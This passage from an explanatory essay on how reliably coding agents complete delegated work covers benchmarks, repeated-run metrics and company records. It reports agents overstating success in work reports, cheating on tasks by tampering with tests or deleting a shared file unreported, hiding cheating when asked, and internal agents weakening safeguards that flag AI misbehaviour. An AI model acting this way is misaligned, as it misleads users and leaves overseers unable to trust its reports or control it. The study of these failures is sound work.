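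The people METR times are also newcomers to the code. METR therefore advises reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need, not someone who already knows the project. Replacing the payment library takes two hours for a programmer who knows the web shop, but a contractor who has never seen it might need six. If the programmer looks up her own two hours on Opus 4.6's curve, she finds a success rate of about 75%, while the rate for a six-hour task is 60%. The first figure is well above the 61% at which delegation with a check became worthwhile in the web shop, and the second is just below it. Newer models would do better at both lengths, but she would still overestimate their success if she looked up her own time.

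### Passing tests and passing review

METR uses automatic checks to decide whether a task counts as a success. *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, which METR published in August 2025, compared this standard with human review to find out how much it misses. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers also read the work as the projects' maintainers would when deciding what to accept, and found none of it ready to use as it stood. It lacked tests of its own, adequate documentation or tidy formatting, and some of it was poorly written.

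Code that passed the tests still needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. If every success in the web shop needed 25 minutes of repair, delegation with a check would become worthwhile at 69% success instead of 61%. The sample was small and the model is now old, so the 38% is only of historical interest. However, a larger study also found a gap between the two standards.

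That study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its change repairs the fault. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change and, if not, the main reason why.

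The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Reviewers are apparently strict or inconsistent even with good work, so a raw rejection rate would have made the agents look worse than they were. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and others did not properly fix the fault.

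The first of those reasons is less alarming than the other two, because a badly written change may still work well for customers and cause trouble only for the next programmer who edits the file. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. They ran on models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study gives no rejection rate for the agents of late 2026. It does show that a test score can be far higher than the share of work a project would accept.

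### Worn-out benchmarks and flawed tests

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value for comparing leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, which can make an agent look less capable than it is. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which can inflate their scores.

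METR, too, removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40 for Time Horizon 1.1, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The problem extends beyond programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had newly reviewed eight benchmarks of various kinds. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

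Newer, harder benchmarks still show differences between the leading models, though perhaps not for long. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses real software projects, in June 2026, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores are lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of long jobs carried out by typing commands. MindStudio, a software vendor, lists about 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

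The models' ranking depends on the test. Astra is slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scores 164 points to Fable 5.1's 167 on an index that combines several programming benchmarks. Gaps this small don't help much in choosing an agent for a payment job.

Results also depend on the harness. When METR moved its tests from its own system to one developed by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. A programmer who uses the same model in a different product may therefore see a different success rate.

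### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

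Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the tasks succeeded. Finishing the job might also take a human more than a third of the usual time, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

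GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Someone who read only the write-up would have had no obvious reason to doubt the finding.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. The test covers a few tasks at one research institute, and only some of them involve programming, so we can't use its results to estimate how often a model would succeed at replacing a payment library.

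The test also leaves out work that Epoch has begun to hand over. The original set included making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch removed the task and now partly automates it. That success rate would be too low for refund code, but it is good enough for a chart, probably because staff can see at a glance whether the chart is right and ask for another if it isn't.

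## Tests of consistency: repeated runs, confidence and reports of success

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures follow a pattern, as with the two agents that each updated 90 shops out of 100. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts at a set of programming jobs. The first is erratic, with a 70% chance of success on every job. The second is a specialist that always succeeds on 70% of the jobs and always fails on the rest.

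Running each job several times shows the difference. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, has a counterpart in pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then for a single task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks, which gives the two agents very different results:

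| Agent | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Specialist | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A user can learn to predict only the specialist's failures, and only if the jobs it fails have something recognisable in common. Running a job twice can expose the erratic agent's failures, because one run will succeed and the other fail 42% of the time. A second run won't expose the specialist's failures, because they are the same every time.

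Pass@k is more useful when an easy, reliable check can identify the good attempt, while pass^k matters more when the work goes live without such a check.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at simulated customer-service tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. A fully erratic agent with the same average would have had a pass^8 of 2%, and a pure specialist 61%.

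In 2025, METR found that tasks split evenly between those GPT-5 always solved, never solved and sometimes solved, which puts that agent closer to the specialist. If it solved tasks in the last group half the time, its pass^5 was about 34%, compared with 3% for an agent with an even chance on every task.

A handful of runs can't show that an agent always succeeds, though. With METR's usual six runs per task, an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six more than half the time. Six successes out of six only rule out success rates below about 61% (with 95% confidence), whereas skipping the check in the web shop made sense above a success rate of 93.5%.

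### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures for their four properties of reliability and applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

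Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that tools returned. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. The main measures all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Property | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
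| Consistency | Same time and cost on every run | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
| Robustness | Success despite faults, new formats or rewording | Success rate with the disturbance ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, for tasks grouped by confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
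| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the two | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Harm from broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

Two other consistency measures compare the mix and the order of an agent's actions from run to run. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

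Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, covers the same 15 models and shows that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and neither benchmark is mainly about programming, so the results don't show how consistent coding agents are in December 2026.

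The slow rise in reliability also depends partly on how the researchers define reliability. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. As it improves, its score falls to 0 when it succeeds half the time, then rises back to 1 when it always succeeds. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, almost the same as an agent that solves 79.1%. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's informal account of the research, explains that the team designed the measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. That is reasonable for studying reliability as a separate quality, but it means that an agent can become far more useful while its consistency score stays flat.

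The team also concedes that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through its early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. The team doesn't expect this to happen, because it thinks going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The consistency scores are easier to interpret when converted to the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. With five runs, a task with such mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04. The four most accurate agents on the tracker score between 0.81 and 0.87, so they must have had mixed results on between 14% and 30% of tasks. An earlier version of the research gave much lower scores, from 0.30 to 0.75, because a faulty formula counted every task with mixed results as zero.

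Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rewording an instruction caused more failures. On the tracker, it reduced agents' successes by between 4% and 24%. A programmer who phrases the payment job slightly differently may therefore get a different result, even if the agent handled the first version well. When agents broke a rule on τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

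### Longer jobs

Khanal and colleagues studied how the results of repeated runs change as tasks get longer. They gave ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three runs per task in each of two harnesses. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more.

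Scores fell most in programming, where the average with partial credit dropped from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it dropped only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only a few actions from an agent, whereas programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

Success on short tasks predicted success on long ones poorly. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but fell to 67% on the longest, while three other models stayed at about 80% or above. A quarter of its runs on the longest tasks ended before it had completed the first part, compared with 1% on the shortest. Someone who tested these models on five-minute fixes could easily have picked the wrong one for a two-hour migration. However, the harness stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which may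 have lowered success rates most on the longest tasks.

The study is less informative about consistency itself. It measures variability by comparing the spread of success rates across long tasks with the spread across short ones. The strongest models have the highest values, about 2.4 to 2.6, which Khanal and colleagues take as a sign of capability. But the spread largely follows from the average success rate. It is small when an agent succeeds on nearly everything and grows as the average falls towards 50%. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of shorter tasks and 83% of longer ones, and those averages alone would produce a value of about 2.2, close to the reported 2.5. The measure therefore can't show whether an agent's results on repeated runs of the same task become more erratic as tasks get longer.

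### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An inconsistent agent would be much easier to use if it reported higher confidence after successes than after failures, because users could then choose which results to check. This property is called discrimination, and an agent can be calibrated without it. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every job is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which jobs to check.

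Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents on the tracker have discrimination scores from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent, which solves 80% of tasks, scores 0.54, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding where to look for faults, at least on tasks like these.

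Programmers seldom ask for a percentage anyway. They read the agent's final report, which usually states flatly that the work is done.

### False claims in work reports

Yang and colleagues checked 435 such reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents in public software projects. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and the record of the agent's actions up to that point, and a second verified the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could support, but not just because a test was missing.

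At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37%, and 100 of those reports contained more than one. The 37% doesn't measure how often the jobs failed, because some of the claims were harmless slips in reports on sound work, and a job can also fail even if the report on it is accurate. The developers had volunteered to publish their sessions, so the rate may be different inside companies.

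To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers analysed 339 others that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
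| Faulty explanation | 12% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check was for the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so it probably contains too few subtle errors.

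In many of these reports, the agent had real evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed. The 225 tests did pass, for example, and the old version was healthy. The claim about refunds in the web shop report also goes beyond the tests that passed. About a fifth of the challenged claims were of this type. They were promises about behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle.

### Cheating on tasks

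An agent can also produce misleading evidence by cheating. In the web shop, six tests failed until the agent corrected the conversion from euros to cents. It could instead have deleted those tests or changed their expected results. Its report that all tests pass would then have been true, even though the conversion was still wrong.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and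 finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between models are very large:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

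These rates are averages over scenarios, so they have the same weakness as an average success rate. A model that cheats in 20% of runs might cheat every time in five scenarios and never in the other 20, or occasionally in all 25.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. Instructions can matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A programmer who writes only "make the tests pass" may invite the same behaviour, especially if the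 project already contains such shortcuts.

Cheating is hard to count because someone has to recognise it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models given hacking tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute used a language model to search the records for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids part of this problem by planting shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method doesn't measure how often agents invent their own shortcuts.

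### Why a false success costs more than an open failure

Suppose the web shop agent fails and says so. The programmer has spent 10 minutes on instructions and then spends 120 doing the job herself, for a total of 130 minutes. If the agent fails but reports success, she also spends 25 minutes checking its work. The check catches 80% of failures, and she then does the job herself. Each failure she misses leads to a loss of 600 minutes. The total then averages 251 minutes, nearly twice as much. It would be higher still if she checked less carefully because the agent had reported success.

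False reports of success also add time to the jobs that succeed, because the programmer can't tell true reports from false ones and has to check both. If an agent succeeded in only 80% of jobs but reported every failure, she would never need to check, and a job would take 34 minutes on average. With an agent that succeeded in 95% of jobs but always reported success, the average would be 40 minutes even if she skipped the check, so with these numbers the less capable agent is the better one to use.

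No agent admits every failure, but it doesn't have to. What matters for skipping the check is how often the work is right when the agent reports success. If an agent succeeds in 80 jobs out of 100 and admits 72% of its 20 failures, it reports success in about 86 jobs, and 93.5% of those reports are true. That is the threshold at which skipping the check begins to pay. (The calculation assumes that the agent never reports a failure when the work is sound.)

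False claims take time to sort out even when users catch them. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving one typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity, and one case in ten took more than half an hour. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, as well as any false claims that nobody challenged.

An unchallenged claim can also mislead whoever works on the code next. Agents that resume a long job often rely on records of earlier sessions. If another agent later rebuilds the web shop's refund screen, it may read in those records that refunds work as before and copy the call that omits the amount.

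## Success rates in real delegated work

Some companies that build coding agents now publish how well agents do on work their own staff delegate. These records cover real jobs rather than tasks chosen by benchmark designers, but staff decide which jobs to delegate, and there may be no test to determine whether the agent succeeded.

### How OpenAI grades its agents

The most detailed records come from two OpenAI reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The September report covers most uses of coding agents in the company's research organisation. It calls everyone there a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

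OpenAI graded the work with an "agentic classifier", a language model that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. The company grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July.

The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

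Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as the September report did, can make a success rate too high or too low. Suppose staff delegate 100 tasks, of which 32 succeed, 38 fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The published rate would be 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Faults that nobody has noticed are also hard for a classifier to count. In the web shop, it would find passing tests, a confident report and a programmer who had moved on to other work. Some faults are discovered only after release. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which OpenAI published results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

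The time bands are uncertain too, because they are based on estimates of how long a person would take. If OpenAI's estimates are as rough as METR's, which can be off by a factor of four, a 45-minute job could end up in the two-to-four-hour band.

### Success with some help

Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks without intervention, and some of the other 54% may have succeeded after a researcher corrected the agent or answered a question. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overlooks the difference between needing help and failing. The article's summary gives agents a 75% failure rate on one kind of programming, where OpenAI had estimated 25% success without help.

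Helping an agent when it gets stuck can determine whether delegation saves time. At 46% success, the earlier formula gives an average of 152 minutes for the web shop's job, compared with 120 minutes by hand. But that formula leaves out the possibility that a user rescues a failing run. If the agent succeeds alone in 46% of jobs, succeeds after 15 minutes of help in another 34%, and fails in the remaining 20%, the average falls to 83 minutes. Such rescues may explain why OpenAI's researchers delegate so much at success rates that look too low.

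The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and that more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. At that average running time, a researcher who watched agents for a full eight-hour day could give each hour of agent work only about ten minutes of attention. Some of this work may not need a researcher's direct attention, since the September report's count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which other agents start.

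Runtime measures how much the agents work, not how well, and researchers still complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. The web shop formula also leaves out the cost of running the agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000.

An agent can also finish a task without help and still cause damage elsewhere. EconoTimes mentions a separate OpenAI report from October, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A success rate based only on whether the agent finished its task might not reflect such damage.

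### People choose what to delegate

Success varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers. A company-wide average therefore depends heavily on which tasks people delegate.

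A change in the mix of tasks could produce an increase as large as the one OpenAI reported, even if the models stayed the same. Suppose staff delegated only these two kinds of work. The average would be 25% with no monitoring tasks and 46% if monitoring grew to 39% of tasks. This is an extreme example, but the September report did find notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August.

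Staff may also have learned which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) notes that ChatGPT remained the company's default AI tool for work for the first few months after Codex's public release, so many employees had little experience delegating at the start of 2026. A researcher who has watched an agent fail at serving code three times may stop delegating that work, which raises the success rate even though the agent hasn't improved at it.

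Selection can also hide progress, because people may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which keeps the average success rate down. OpenAI found that staff were delegating more high-level and long tasks over the year. Grouping tasks by how long they take a person removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

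A company could separate the effect of better models from that of better choices of what to delegate by running its October models on the tasks staff delegated in March, or by choosing at random which tasks go to an agent. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that both contributed, in unknown proportions.

The records also can't show how well agents would do the work that people don't delegate. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that evaluations have also concentrated on narrow tasks with easily verified results, whereas researchers often have to backtrack or try an unconventional approach before they know what success would look like.

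The 46% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding at an individual programmer's next job. It was measured on jobs that other people thought worth delegating, given their own experience of what agents can do.

### Three companies, three measures

Anthropic and Google have published figures that look comparable with OpenAI's but measure different things:

| Company | What the figure counts | Result |
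|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 46% in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development led by Claude, weighted by human working time | 26% in August 2026 |
| Google | Code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute | About 88%, reported in October 2026 |

The Anthropic figure, up from under 1% in February, comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Google figure comes from *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article by the news site Decrypt.

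If the web shop's agent stops to ask what a partial refund should do, gets a one-line answer and finishes the job correctly, OpenAI wouldn't count the job as a success without intervention. Google would probably count it among the 88%, and Anthropic would probably count it as work led by Claude. The same job would make Anthropic's agents look more independent and OpenAI's and Google's look less so.

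The figures also differ in what they leave out. OpenAI's success rate excludes work that staff never delegate, but such work lowers the share that Claude leads. Anthropic's and Google's figures aren't success rates, because an agent can lead a project, or change code without help, and still get it wrong.

The share of code a model writes differs from the share of work it leads. In June 2026, The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two months later, Anthropic put the share of work led by Claude at 26%. A model can write most of the code while people decide what the code should do.

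Outsiders can only partly check such claims. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment suggests that Anthropic benefits from its agents, but it gives no success rate for the tasks staff delegate to them.

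### How far workplace results fall short of benchmarks

Naam argues that workplace records contradict the most influential charts of AI progress. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. By his calculation, the extrapolated 26.7 hours mentioned earlier is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

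The size of the gap depends on the comparison. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The ratios are 111 and 114 when the comparison is with *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check. Suppose success falls with task length along a logistic curve like METR's, and each band's success rate applies at its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones). The curves then give these horizons:

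| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The table also fits his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict. In this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

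But the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending each curve far below the shortest tasks used to draw it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain as well. In an addendum, he answers an objection that the capability index behind the 26.7 hours might not be the ideal measure. METR's own results give a smaller gap. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report at 50% success is about 12 times the 50% horizon in the table. The best models' 80% horizon would be about 2.6 hours if it is the same fraction of their 50% horizon as Claude Opus 4.6's was. That is roughly ten times the 16 minutes, which is still a large gap but much smaller than a 133-fold one.

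The addendum's second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case OpenAI's and Google's records would understate what the best agents can do. Benchmarks offer little support for such a large lead, since GPT-6 Astra was only slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the programming index mentioned earlier. Because the size of the lead is uncertain, Naam asks Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

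The third objection is that real work can include impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove. A researcher may ask an agent to use a file that doesn't exist or to fix a fault in a system it can't reach. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible as requested, the agent must succeed in 94% of the possible ones to succeed in 80% overall. On Opus 4.6's curve, this requirement cuts the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about seven. Impossible tasks could therefore produce a tenfold gap at 80% success without any difference in ability. They would explain much less of the gap at 50%, where the horizon would fall only from 12 hours to about six and a half.

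Part of the remaining gap could arise because METR times people who are new to the code, while an estimate for a company's own researchers may assume that they know it well. In the web shop, that difference in familiarity changed the time taken by a factor of three.

Different collections of tasks can also give very different time horizons. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR also says that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect hours of work.

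A tenfold gap between benchmark and workplace results supports Naam's warning about benchmark curves, but it doesn't prove that either measurement is wrong. His stronger claim, that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasters think, depends on the 80% horizons, which are the least certain figures in the comparison.

### Changes that reviewers accept

Many software projects already record whether maintainers accept a proposed change. A programmer submits edits to shared code as a pull request, which the maintainers can accept, send back or reject. METR's study of maintainers showed that acceptance is a stricter standard than passing the tests.

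Acceptance rates from live projects can overstate how often agents succeed, because users discard some of the work before submitting it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 changes, its users throw away 40 and submit 60, and the maintainers accept 48. The acceptance rate is 80%, but only 48% of the attempts led to an accepted change. The rate also doesn't distinguish between a change accepted as the agent wrote it and one that a human rewrote twice.

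Reviewers' workload can also affect the acceptance rate. According to The Next Web, Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in mid-2026, about 2.6 million a week. Inside Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck. If maintainers have more changes than they have time to read, a rising acceptance rate could mean that agents write better code or that reviewers look less closely.

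### Large rewrites

Some of the most impressive delegated jobs of 2026 were far longer than eight hours. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November, puts the AI bill at about $120,000.

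Nobody could check work on this scale mainly by reading it. At 500 lines an hour, reading Bun's original code once would take more than 1,000 hours. Programmers can better check a rewrite by running the old and new programs on the same input and comparing the results, because the old program shows what the new one should do. When the results differ, the agent has a specific failure to fix, and it can repeat the comparison after every repair.

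This also helps explain how agents can complete a huge rewrite even though they still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If an automatic comparison exposes most mistakes soon after the agent makes them, the agent can fix them before building on them. A large rewrite then becomes a long series of small jobs, each with its own test.

The web shop could use the same method. Before the old payment library is removed, the programmer could replay last year's refunds through both versions in a test system and compare the amounts. If a customer had returned one item from a larger order, the old version would refund €12 and the new one €90. She would find the fault without having known that partial refunds were a risk. But if all of last year's refunds were for whole orders, the two versions would agree and she would miss the fault.

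Comparing a rewrite with the old program also preserves that program's mistakes, and it doesn't work for a new feature, which has no earlier version to match. An agent's success at a rewrite is therefore weak evidence of how well it would design a better refund policy.

These reports also don't provide a success rate. Engineers have more reason to publicise a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned after three weeks, so the number of attempts is unknown. The amount of labour saved is also uncertain. GitHub's engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, but no team did it by hand for comparison. The engineers in these projects may also have been unusually good at directing agents and spotting when one had gone wrong.

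## Laboratory research on people monitoring automation that rarely fails

Company records show how many tasks agents finish, but not how many faults people catch or miss along the way. Psychologists studied a similar question long before coding agents existed, mostly to understand work in cockpits and control rooms. In their experiments, a machine does part of a job and a person has to notice when the machine goes wrong.

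Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are bad at monitoring automation. Engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but the operators are left with every task the engineers can't work out how to automate, including watching for faults. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

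A company also installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She can't follow them at the computer's speed, so she can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. She also lacks the knowledge that comes from doing the work. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who only watches has to work that out after something has gone wrong, much like the web shop's programmer when she comes back from lunch to nine changed files.

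Bainbridge argued from examples and ran no experiment of her own to measure how much people miss.

### Two hours with four gauges

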